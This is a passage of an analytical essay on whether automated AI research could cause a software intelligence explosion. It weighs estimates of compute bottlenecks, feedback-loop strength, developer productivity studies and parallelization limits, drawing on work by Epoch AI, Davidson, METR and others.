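They describe the results as similar in every case, but the estimate of 0.89 in the last row is on the other side of 1. Its standard error is 0.10, which is too large to show whether σ is above or below 1.

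The price adjustment accounts for better algorithms, which let researchers learn more from each hour of chip time. The real cost of an experiment has therefore fallen faster than the rental price of a chip. If algorithms double in efficiency every eight months, the adjusted price of compute fell so far that the companies' extra purchases look like a modest response, and the estimate of σ is 0.89.

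All of these estimates assume that companies minimize their costs at market prices, which AI companies may not do. Anthropic has received billions of dollars from Amazon, which also supplies it with chips, so the two may not trade at market prices. Many employees at AI companies receive much of their pay in shares whose value has risen enormously. The main cost of hiring quickly may be training and managing new staff, which doesn't appear in wages.

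One critic guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would speed up its progress by 50%, while doubling its chips would speed it up by 18%. A company with these returns should spend about $2.50 on researchers for every dollar of research compute. OpenAI spent 70 cents on researchers per dollar of research compute in 2024. If the guess is even roughly right for OpenAI too, the company isn't dividing its budget the way the method requires.

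The method also treats σ as a constant, although AI research changed a great deal between 2014 and 2024. In a software loop, σ could change again as automated labor grows far beyond anything in the data. If σ began above 1 and later fell below 1, progress would accelerate at first and then slow down. In a paper with Cunningham and colleagues a year later, Whitfill and Wu still treat the compute bottleneck as a possibility and allow the elasticities to change.

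### Epoch AI's case for a bottleneck

Before anyone had made a direct estimate, researchers borrowed values from other industries. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* cites a 2014 study by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval, who put σ between labor and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. According to Epoch AI, substitution this weak would end a software loop before efficiency had improved tenfold.

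The essay doesn't derive that figure, which depends on more than σ. With α at 0.5 and ρ at −0.4, the loop speeds up until efficiency has improved 5.7-fold if r is 3, or 16-fold if r is 4. If r is 2 or below, the loop never speeds up. The claim therefore holds for many plausible values of r but doesn't follow from the manufacturing estimate alone.

Epoch AI says it knows of no good estimate for AI research, but it offers two more pieces of indirect evidence. One is that AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress of any software field, each three- to fourfold a year. Epoch AI had earlier suggested that the two are linked because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms. But both trends could also have a common cause, such as the money and talent that have poured into AI.

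The other piece of evidence is that better programming tools had already automated much research work without causing a dramatic acceleration. METR's later finding that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress weakens this argument but doesn't determine ρ. The 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred is below every ceiling in the table. With α at 0.5, that speed-up would require 2.9 times as much labor if ρ is 0, 3.1 times if ρ is −0.2 and 5.7 times if ρ is −1. Data on how much AI adds to research labor could perhaps rule out −1, but they would have to be extremely precise to distinguish 0 from −0.2.

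Epoch AI concludes that people should treat a software-only explosion as unlikely by default, though it can't rule out that σ in AI research is 1 or higher.

### Davidson's reasons for expecting a weaker one

Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He reports that economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives ceilings from about 2 to 100. He finds a ceiling below 10 implausible for AI research and doubts one below 30.

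These judgments come from conversations with AI researchers about how they would use unlimited labor. They could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, design each one more carefully and optimize every part of the software. Extra thought would help a washing-machine factory far less. Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

Davidson starts with a judgment of how fast research could possibly go and uses the formula to work out which ρ would allow that speed. The resulting ρ is only as reliable as that judgment.

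Davidson's argument from long-run data has more evidence behind it. Most estimates of ρ measure how output responds over a short period, and estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to 0. Charles Jones has suggested that businesses can't use a sudden influx of workers well with their existing equipment, but eventually invent methods that suit the new ratio of workers to equipment. This might take factories decades, but Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI systems might reorganize their research in days or weeks. They would still need to test new methods, and if the tests need scarce compute, the reorganization could take much longer.

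Davidson also argues that the economic estimates cover only adding more workers, whereas a software loop would produce smarter and faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one rather than its median one. That exceeds the ceiling of 5.7 from the manufacturing estimate, even though no researcher would be smarter than today's best. If the guess is roughly right, either ρ is higher than −0.4 in AI research or the formula can't represent improvements in quality.

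His last argument is that AI research can advance by several routes, whereas the formula assumes that the scarcest input limits progress. Researchers might learn to extrapolate from small experiments, build better tools around existing models or use AI to generate training data, and they need only one route that isn't limited by compute.

Taking all this together, Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone will raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in less than a year. At the usual estimate of threefold growth a year, this would take more than ten years. Software would therefore have to improve, on average, more than ten times as fast as it has recently, which is possible if the ceiling is 32 but not if it is 5.7.

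Davidson isn't sure he disagrees with Epoch AI's conclusion, and his estimate of a 10–40% chance fits the word "unlikely". They differ more on how much weight to give evidence from manufacturing. Davidson's estimate also combines the chance of a bottleneck with the chance that returns to research are high enough, so it isn't a probability for ρ alone.

He also thinks that compute is unlikely to block an explosion in its early stages for any ρ in his preferred range. That is reasonable for the first hundredfold increase in labor. But after a 1,000-fold increase, progress is 32 times as fast as today if ρ is 0 and only 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2. The feedback weakens even sooner, because it depends on how much the next addition of labor helps.

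### Stretching the formula over many orders of magnitude

In manufacturing studies, the ratio of labor to capital typically changes by about a factor of two. A software loop could change the ratio of labor to compute by a factor of thousands or millions. Davidson calls this extrapolation heroic and notes that economists use the formula largely because it is convenient.

Critics have shown that the results can be strange. In one example, a slow researcher named Bob has all of today's chips to himself. If he treats his own situation as the starting point and sets ρ at −0.5, he will conclude that billions of brilliant AI researchers could make progress at most four times as fast as he does. Today's companies already make progress much more than four times as fast as Bob would.

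A defender of the formula can answer that Bob chose the wrong starting point. He already has more chips than he can use, so labor is far scarcer for him than compute, and α can't be 0.5. Today's companies, by contrast, pay researchers enormous salaries and still want more chips, which suggests that neither input is overwhelmingly scarce.

The history of AI is harder to reconcile with an elasticity of substitution (σ) below 1. One critic estimated that the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while the number of researchers grew by three or four. Compute per researcher therefore rose at least 10,000-fold. If the two inputs are in balance today and ρ is −0.4, doubling the number of researchers at the start of that period would have sped up progress by less than 2%. If they were in balance at the start, extra compute should add almost nothing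 to progress now. With σ below 1, companies should also have spent a shrinking share of their research budgets on compute as it got cheaper, but that share rose.

Counting near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute avoids most of this problem, because the number of such experiments hasn't grown in the same way. In a discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, one participant noted that nobody had defended the simple version, which uses raw compute. Skeptics had said only that compute for experiments is a bottleneck, which could mean either version.

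The participants also considered a world in which compute had grown just as much but no experiment could be larger than AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. One thought extra compute would probably have stopped helping, because there wouldn't have been enough people to plan so many small experiments. Another replied that researchers could have automated the search by having computers try huge numbers of variations. If so, compute can replace research labor even when the reverse isn't possible.

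The constant-elasticity formula can't represent that asymmetry because, when σ is below 1, it limits what either input can achieve without the other. In a different equation, more compute could always speed up progress, while labor multiplied the result by a factor with a fixed maximum, perhaps because there is a limit to how well anyone can design an experiment. That model would fit the historical growth in compute and still predict a bottleneck in a software loop.

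The near-frontier version also fits poorly with history. Davidson points out that the world's capacity for near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. If these experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed. This is strong evidence against a σ near zero, unless much of the measured progress came from larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest. It is weaker evidence against a σ of 0.7, since more researchers could have made up for some of the lost experiments.

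### Better software can make experiments cheaper

The conditions for an explosion in Whitfill and Wu's model assume that experimental compute is fixed. But researchers need compute to run experiments, and better algorithms can reduce the compute each experiment takes. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers and perhaps twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. If both inputs double, research effort doubles too, whatever the value of σ, and progress speeds up if r is above 1.

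A model discussed on LessWrong builds this effect into a growth equation in the style of Jones. It can be written as

growth rate of A = c × (A^m × K)^a × (A^n × L)^b / A^β

The exponent m measures how much software improvements increase the effective compute from a given stock of chips, and n measures how much they increase the effectiveness of researchers. The exponents a and b are the elasticities of progress with respect to compute and research labor, and c is a constant. With the stock of chips fixed, progress speeds up if am + bn exceeds β.

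Suppose that a is two thirds, b is one third and β is 0.8. If better software only adds researchers, so that m is 0 and n is 1, the sum is 0.33 and progress slows down. If it also reduces the compute experiments need at the same rate, m is 1 too, the sum is 1 and progress speeds up. The sum is also 1 if m is 0 and n is 3, meaning that AI researchers improve much faster than software efficiency. Nobody has measured n directly, and no other field is a good comparison, because discoveries elsewhere don't make the researchers more capable.

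Supporters of this approach argue that the constant-elasticity formula describes only how inputs combine at one moment, whereas an explosion depends on how discoveries change those inputs over time. This is a fair objection to inferring a permanent limit directly from a low σ. But the Jones-style equation multiplies compute and labor together, which is equivalent to setting σ at 1, so it rules out a ceiling by assumption.

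The two approaches are also compatible, and Whitfill and Wu's model already combines them. It leaves out only the effect of better software on experiments. Adding that effect would remove σ from the explosion condition if better software reduced the compute needed for experiments and for AI labor at exactly the same rate.

Those rates may differ, because experiments mostly use compute to train models, while automated researchers mostly use it to run them. If σ is below 1, the input that grows more slowly determines the pace. An explosion then requires r to be above 1 for both training efficiency and running efficiency, assuming improvements in each get harder to find over time.

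The effect disappears if useful experiments must stay close to the size of the leading model. Better algorithms improve that model as much as they improve the experiments, so an experiment on a model of comparable capability still uses the same fraction of the company's chips. A company could avoid this for a while by holding its leading model at a fixed capability and training new versions with less and less compute. It could then run more experiments, but it would delay making its best model more capable.

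The argument therefore depends on whether small experiments can show what works at large scale. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Low-compute experiments may reveal little about ever larger models, but researchers can already make some predictions from very small models, and further research could improve them.

### Disagreements about values and about the equation

If everyone accepted the constant-elasticity formula with compute held fixed, Epoch AI and Davidson would disagree about the value of ρ. A ρ of −0.4 limits progress to about six times today's pace, while −0.2 allows 32 times and 0 sets no limit. The weight α could be measured fairly easily from company records, but m and n in the Jones-style equation would be much harder to measure.

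Setting up the equation means deciding whether K stands for chips, experiments of a fixed capability or near-frontier experiments. It also means deciding whether σ stays constant, whether smarter researchers count as more researchers, and whether labor and compute limit each other symmetrically. These choices can matter more than the parameter values. When Whitfill and Wu redefined one input, their estimate of σ went from 2.58 to −0.10. Another 20 years of the same data would make both estimates more precise without showing which definition is right.

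*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers, which would directly test how well labor makes up for missing compute. But the experiment would cover only the range that human teams can reach, and in the table of ceilings, the rows for ρ between −0.2 and 0 differ clearly only after labor has grown a hundredfold or more.

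## How much a more capable model adds to research

The returns to research and the elasticity of substitution matter most after full automation, when AI systems supply all the research labor. Today people still direct the work and do much of it, so whether the feedback loop can already sustain itself depends on how much research improves when the AI they use gets a little better.

### Three links in the loop

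Cunningham and colleagues break the loop into three links. AI progress keeps speeding up, with no growth in the human workforce or the stock of chips, if

returns to research × research response × capability response > 1

As before, r is the returns to research. The research response is the percentage increase in research effort when AI models become 1% more capable. Research effort here combines human researchers, AI systems working as researchers and experimental compute. The capability response is the percentage increase in capability when algorithms become 1% more efficient and training compute stays the same.

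This condition applies at any level of automation. If AI were useless for research, the research response would be zero and there would be no loop. Chan and colleagues assumed that under full automation, research effort rises in proportion to software quality. The two responses then multiply to 1, so the condition becomes the familiar r > 1.

Capability has no natural unit, so Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the index uses a technique from educational testing, where students who sat different exams are compared by estimating each student's ability and each exam's difficulty together. The size of an ECI point doesn't affect the condition. If points were half as large, each one would add half as much to research, but the same improvement in algorithms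 would raise a model's score by twice as many points.

### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 and the capability response at 6.5. The second figure is the slope of a line fitted to models' ECI scores against the logarithm of their training compute. With that slope, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 ECI points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount.

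They found almost no evidence for the research response, so they calculated how large it would have to be. One divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, so each additional ECI point must raise research effort by about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so the company would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

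For comparison, they looked at the progress since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding tool, Claude Code. Studies at the time had not shown a clear benefit from AI in software engineering. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. That works out to about 9% per point, compounded. A rate of 15% per point would have required about a tenfold gain.

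Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not self-sustaining now but seems to be getting stronger. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The 9% figure is an average over 16 points, so the latest points may be worth more and the earliest ones less. Chan and colleagues write that productivity gains are below the threshold and probably approaching it, but they cite the same calibration, so their statement isn't a second measurement.

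Multiplying the three values gives the loop a strength of about 0.6. A loop weaker than 1 can still speed up progress considerably. Suppose the strength is 0.5, and more people and chips improve algorithms by 1%. The better AI then adds another 0.5%, then another 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. With steady growth in people and chips, progress would eventually become twice as fast as it would be without the loop, then stop accelerating. So even if AI has doubled the pace of progress at a company, the acceleration need not be self-sustaining.

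### Trying other values

The table below shows how Cunningham and colleagues' result changes with other estimates, which they did not test. It uses their condition and their 16 points, and keeps their assumption that research effort triples each year. The lowest and highest rates of algorithmic progress come from the published estimates, and the smaller productivity gains come from a METR survey.

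| | Algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in research needed per ECI point | 18% | 15% | 7% |
| Loop strength if AI made research 1.4 times as productive (2% per point) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Loop strength at 2 times (4% per point) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Loop strength at 4 times (9% per point) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The loop sustains itself only if the highest estimates of algorithmic progress and productivity are both right. Even that case is doubtful, because it implies faster growth in the ECI than has been observed. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. With a capability response of 6.5, a tenfold improvement in algorithms each year would add 15 points a year, and training compute, which has been growing at least fourfold a year, would add another nine. A total of 14 would require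 a capability response of about 3.8, which would reduce the loop's strength from 1.2 to 0.7.

The 9% is probably too high as well. It comes from treating a fourfold gain in engineers' productivity as a fourfold gain in research effort, but research also needs experimental compute, which AI doesn't multiply in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labor's share of research effort is the same, a fourfold gain in labor raises research effort only 1.6-fold, which works out to 3% per point.

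Research inputs have also grown faster lately, which would raise the threshold. The calibration leaves out OpenAI's recent surge in compute for internal coding. More recently, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, though this includes compute for serving customers. If research effort grew fivefold a year and algorithms still improved threefold, each ECI point would have to add 23%. But the extra inputs may have sped up algorithmic progress too, which would bring the threshold back down.

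A company would also struggle to measure the effect of a single point. Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's o3 model runs from 145.3 to 148.5, so the index can't reliably separate two models one point apart. Researchers can compare models 10 or 20 points apart, but the effect of each point on research may change over that range.

Spending data offer a different way to estimate the research response. If a company divides its research budget efficiently, the share it spends on running AI researchers shows how much 1% more of them would add to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues multiply this share by the value of one more ECI point, measured in extra copies of the same model. They put that value at 0.15 to 0.3, so one more point is worth as much as 15–30% more copies. At the upper value, the loop would sustain itself only if running AI researchers took about half of the research budget,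 and at the lower value only if it took the entire budget. The values of 0.15 and 0.3 come from two older studies that used different tasks, so they could easily be out of date.

### Trials and surveys

The only evidence from randomized trials comes from outside the leading AI companies. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, had them list their planned tasks, and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%; METR 2026). The developers thought AI had saved them time, and their estimates were wrong by about 40 percentage points on average.

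That trial tested tools that are now old. METR started another in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who had taken part in the earlier trial (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the 47 new developers (from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers the new results unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Others ran several AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) at once and couldn't easily say how long each task took. As AI gets more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it for a comparison.

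METR (2026) therefore surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026. It asked about speed and, separately, about value, which is closer to what the loop depends on. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard ten times as fast but gain little value if the dashboard isn't important and they would otherwise have skipped it. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. Estimates of the gain in value were lower, with medians between 1.4 and 2 depending on the wording of the question.

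The workers surveyed remembered a 1.3-fold gain in value for March 2025, reported a twofold gain for March 2026 and expected a 2.5-fold gain for March 2027. If the best ECI score rises by 14 points a year, the increase from 1.3 to 2 comes to about 3% per point, and the expected increase from 2 to 2.5 comes to less than 2%. The workers therefore expected each point to add less in the coming year, whereas Cunningham and colleagues expect it to add more.

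The survey has other weaknesses. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and just 71 of the respondents were researchers. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in the first trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR could check the published work of two of them and is confident that both exaggerated.

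### Evidence from inside AI companies

Anthropic's fourfold figure comes from a poll of about 130 people on the company's internal chat system. METR suspects that employees answer such questions by imagining how long their current tasks would take without AI, including tasks they would never have attempted without it. That would make the figure too high.

Even an accurate figure for employees' productivity gains would not show how much faster AI progress is. Anthropic estimated that AI would have to raise productivity roughly 40-fold, about ten times the effect the company had observed, to double the overall pace of progress. By this estimate, AI was far from doubling the pace in the spring of 2026. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes the calculation. It guesses that speeding up labor fivefold would be enough, and that the AI Futures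 Model would probably put the figure at around eightfold.

The last column of the table shows what each view implies for a fourfold speed-up, assuming that a given percentage increase in the speed of labor always has the same effect on progress.

| View | Labor speed-up needed to double the pace of AI progress | Pace of progress if labor is 4 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5 times | 1.8 times |
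| AI Futures Model, as Redwood Research understands it | 8 times | 1.6 times |
| Anthropic | About 40 times | 1.3 times |

Anthropic also has measures that don't depend on employees' impressions. Its *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a model into engineering and research. In engineering, the lines of code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues' summary. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, especially if AI writes longer programs for the same purpose. In research, Anthropic compared Claude's decisions with people's. Models released in 2025 made the better decision half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

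AI completes 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision, but this figure is harder to convert into a speedup. If people would otherwise have spent 26% of their time on this work, they could now do about 35% more of everything else. If they would have skipped much of it, the gain is smaller.

OpenAI has published usage figures but no estimate of the overall speed-up. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August, counting eight hours of running time as a workday. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours in total than people. If an agent's hour were worth as much as a person's, research labor would have grown about fourfold. But an agent can run for hours and achieve nothing, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight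 hours needed someone to intervene at least once.

By then the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that is more than $150,000 and $1.75 million respectively. These sums suggest that running AI is becoming a noticeable part of the research budget, as a stronger loop would require, although OpenAI's own costs are presumably below its prices. Researchers also ran more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI had much more compute by then too, so AI may not be the cause. The company expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

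### Signs in the pace of progress

If AI is making research much more productive, AI capabilities should eventually improve faster. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses Anthropic's own ECI estimates, which rose steadily until Mythos Preview. The rate went from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5, or from 15.7 to 67.4 if it changed one model later, with Opus 4.6. The estimated acceleration depends so much on where the break is placed because only about two months separate Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview.

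A much larger model could also have caused such a jump, even if research hadn't sped up. Ramez Naam converted Mythos Preview's score to Epoch AI's public scale and found a less impressive gain, though at least one other score in his chart doesn't match the public figure.

METR's November estimate for Anthropic is newer than the calibration and points to a stronger effect. From it, Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, up from about 1.2 times in May. These figures allow a rough estimate of what the latest ECI points were worth:

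- Suppose that half of AI progress comes from software, as Davidson and Houlden assume, and that AI speeds up only this half. Software progress then went from 1.4 to 2.4 times the pace it would have had without AI.
- At 14 ECI points a year, capability rose by seven points in those six months, so each point added about 8% to the pace of software progress. At Anthropic's faster rate of 28.8 points a year, each point added about 4%.
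- If researchers duplicate some of each other's work, research effort must have grown more than the pace did. If doubling the effort makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, the 8% and 4% become about 15% and 7%.

The highest of these values is at the threshold. The calculation rests on several guesses, and METR's estimate for November was uncertain enough to allow for almost no change since May. Still, the loop may have been closer to sustaining itself in November than the 9% average suggests.

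### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues also consider a version with two kinds of capability instead of one. Narrow capability is the ability to improve algorithms, and broad capability is the ability to do economically valuable work in general. Only narrow capability feeds back into research, so a loop could sustain itself while AI became little better at running a hospital or negotiating a contract.

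Whether broad capability also speeds up depends on how much each improvement in algorithms adds to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every 1% improvement in algorithms makes further improvements come 0.2% faster but add 0.3% less to broad capability. Broad capability would then grow ever more slowly, even as algorithms improved ever faster. This could happen if ordinary scaling is enough for AI to surpass people at improving algorithms, but other work requires data that AI companies don't have.

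Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. They expect it to include algorithm design, mathematics and much of programming, where AI systems can easily check their own work. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about data. An AI agent can change a training program, run it and see whether it got faster, whereas an advance in biology may need slow and expensive experiments.

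Current systems are already uneven in this way. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimization problem, but solve few complex debugging problems. At OpenAI, very little of what agents write is high-level planning. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. None of the models met the standard it expects of employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest ECI scores.

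Those results are also relevant to the 15% threshold, which is based on the assumption that each ECI point adds a fixed amount of help with research. Because the index combines many benchmarks, a model could gain points on tests that have little to do with AI research. It could also become much better at one step of the research and gain hardly any points.

Even on a narrow task, an AI agent's progress can stall quickly. METR researchers had an agent speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. People needed about $2,500 worth of labor for each 1% improvement. The agent found its first improvements for less, but its progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending, apparently because it had used up the easy ones. This was a single run, and a more capable model might find improvements that this one missed.

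A narrow acceleration could also broaden. AI systems used only to raise benchmark scores might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to keep learning while in use. Either discovery would help with work where data are scarce.

AI has had little effect on the wider economy so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. If the loop became self-sustaining while AI's economic effects were still this small, forecasters who track algorithms would see a takeoff well before those who define it by world output, as Christiano does.

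## Limits from parallel work, unautomated tasks and waiting time

Most of the equations so far assume that a company can use any number of researchers at once, that AI can do every research task, and that each improvement immediately helps with the next. None of these assumptions is quite true. Correcting them can rule out a lasting acceleration, change when it starts or only slow it down, depending on which assumption changes and by how much.

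### How many researchers can work at once

The growth equation allows for duplicated work through the exponent λ, but it puts no limit on the number of useful researchers. With λ at 0.4, a billion times as many researchers would make progress about 4,000 times as fast, and adding more would speed it up further. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. He imagines a robot factory whose owners want it to build robots more cheaply. However many of today's engineers join the team, they won't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

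Trammell therefore adds another input he calls parallelization technology, which includes anything that helps researchers divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the factory would count, because engineers could test many changes at once. So would Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project. Research effort then equals the number of researchers available or the number who can work productively in parallel with current technology, whichever is smaller.

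His essay explains this in words. A simple equation with the same logic is

growth rate of A = min(E, P)^λ / A^β

where P is the largest research effort that is useful at any one time. After full automation, E grows in proportion to software quality, A. Suppose that P grows in proportion to A^q, so that q measures how much better software raises the limit. If q is at least 1, the limit keeps up with the supply of researchers and the usual condition, r > 1, still applies. If q is lower, the limit eventually takes over and progress keeps speeding up only if r × q is above 1.

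The table applies this to Chan and colleagues' example, in which r is 1.39 and the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months. The table assumes that the limit applies from the start.

| q | Length of each doubling relative to the one before | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 76% | 17 months |
| 0.9 | 84% | 25 months |
| 0.8 | 93% | 55 months |
| 0.72 | 100% | never |
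| 0.6 | 113% | never |

These rows correspond to the cases Trammell describes, in which an explosion goes ahead as usual, goes ahead more slowly, or gives way to steady growth at a faster rate than before. The last row adds a case in which progress slows down.

Past growth rates can't be used to estimate q. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers, rather than a shortage of ways to use them, has usually held technology back. If so, E was smaller than P throughout the historical record, and the record would look the same whether q was 0.5 or 2. An estimate of r below 1 is still useful, because the loop would then slow down whatever the value of q. But an r above 1 is no longer enough to show that the loop would accelerate. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed period, to see when extra agents stop helping.

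The limit may not apply at first. AI researchers can share code and experiment logs without years of training, and new copies start with everything the old ones know. Trammell therefore expects that replacing people with machines could raise the limit a great deal at once. Suppose the limit is then ten times as high as the first automated workforce needs, and q is 0.6. With Chan and colleagues' values, software would improve about 300-fold in 17 months, and progress would become about nine times as fast. The limit would take hold only after that, and each doubling would then take longer than the last. So a value of q that rules out endless acceleration could still allow an explosion in Chan and colleagues' looser sense.

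More chips don't remove the limit. A company can't try every possible model at once. Even if each parameter were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings. Trammell calculates that a machine storing them all with today's hardware would be far wider than the distance light could have travelled since the universe began. Many experiments also have steps that depend on earlier ones. Extra chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but finishing each one sooner requires faster chips or some other technical advance.

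Trammell's argument concerns only the gains from having more researchers. AI could also speed up research by becoming smarter, and AI systems presumably won't leave to found rival companies, as people do. Copies of the same model currently share the same biases, so a hundred of them may add much less than a hundred people with different views, though developers might learn to make copies that think differently. But in Chan and colleagues' equation, and in most models of the software loop, adding researchers is the main way AI speeds up progress. In those models, the unmeasured value of q can determine whether a lasting acceleration happens.

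### Why the slowest task sets the pace

Some research tasks may remain too hard for AI for a long time. They will slow the rest of research more if tasks are complements, meaning that doing more of one can't easily make up for doing too little of another. For example, a company that has run thousands of experiments still needs to interpret the results. If only people can do that, the results of extra experiments will go unused until someone has time to interpret them.

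*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* includes a formula for this bottleneck. If AI labor is unlimited but the number of human researchers is fixed, the most that research effort can grow is

1 / H^(1/(1−σ))

where H is the share of tasks that only people can do. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, rather than between labor and compute. The table shows how many times larger than the human workforce alone the total research effort could be.

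| Share of tasks left to people | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 10% | 10 | 100 | about 370 |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 | about 130,000 |

When σ is 0, research needs every task in fixed proportions. If AI takes over 90% of the tasks, the company can move all its researchers to the remaining 10%. They can then do ten times as much of that work, so research as a whole can speed up at most tenfold. When σ is higher, extra automated work can partly make up for the shortage of human work, so the ceiling is higher. The paper's main estimates use σ = 0.61, the same value as in *GATE*.

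If the share of tasks that humans do stays fixed, the speed of progress has a finite ceiling and any acceleration has to end. But the ceiling rises as AI learns to do more tasks. Whether progress can keep speeding up therefore depends on how quickly the human share shrinks, though that share doesn't have to reach zero.

### Cheaper AI labor and fewer human tasks

A shrinking human share isn't enough by itself. In the paper's model, AI progress has two effects on research. It lets AI do more of the tasks, which the paper calls capability, and it lets the same chips do more work on the tasks that AI can already do, which the paper calls efficiency. With chips and human labor fixed, a self-sustaining acceleration requires both of these:

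- When cumulative research effort doubles, the amount of AI labor that the chips can supply must more than double.
- When cumulative research effort doubles, the ceiling set by human-only tasks must also more than double.

Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 9,000 more. If AI learns to do more tasks but still needs as much compute to run, the company never has more than 10,000 researchers' worth of labor, so progress slows as discoveries get harder. If AI needs much less compute but people still have to do 10% of the tasks, those tasks limit research speed to the ceiling in the table. A large improvement in either the range of tasks AI can do or its compute efficiency can't make up for too little improvement in the other.

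In terms of the growth equation, suppose that 1% better software raises efficiency by η% (eta) and shrinks the human share by μ% (mu). The two conditions are then

ηλ/β > 1 and μλ/((1−σ)β) > 1

The left-hand sides of the two conditions are the returns to research for efficiency and for capability. If η is 1, the first condition is the familiar r > 1. The second condition is easier to meet when tasks can replace each other, because a higher σ makes its left-hand side larger.

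The paper's central estimate of the efficiency return is 1.07, barely above the threshold. It comes from AI efficiency growing about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. The capability return is much higher, at 3.45, and takes several steps to calculate:

1. METR's time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and the paper attributes 46% of that growth to better software rather than more compute.
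2. Longer tasks are rarer. Based on how long people took to complete METR's 96 test tasks, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people.
3. At these rates, doubling cumulative research effort cuts the human share by a factor of 2.5 and raises the ceiling about 11-fold, when a little over twofold would be enough.

In the capability estimate, the return would fall to about 1.35 if σ were 0 instead of 0.61. It would be about 1.4 if each doubling of the time horizon automated only 30% of the remaining work, the low end of the paper's range. Either change alone leaves the return above 1, but both together would lower it to about 0.5, too low for a self-sustaining acceleration.

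A more basic problem is that the calculation assumes an AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. But length isn't the only thing that makes a task difficult. An experienced researcher might need ten minutes to see that a project isn't worth pursuing, while AI might learn to complete month-long programming projects before it can make that judgment reliably. A few short tasks like this could make the human share shrink more slowly than the trend in time horizons suggests.

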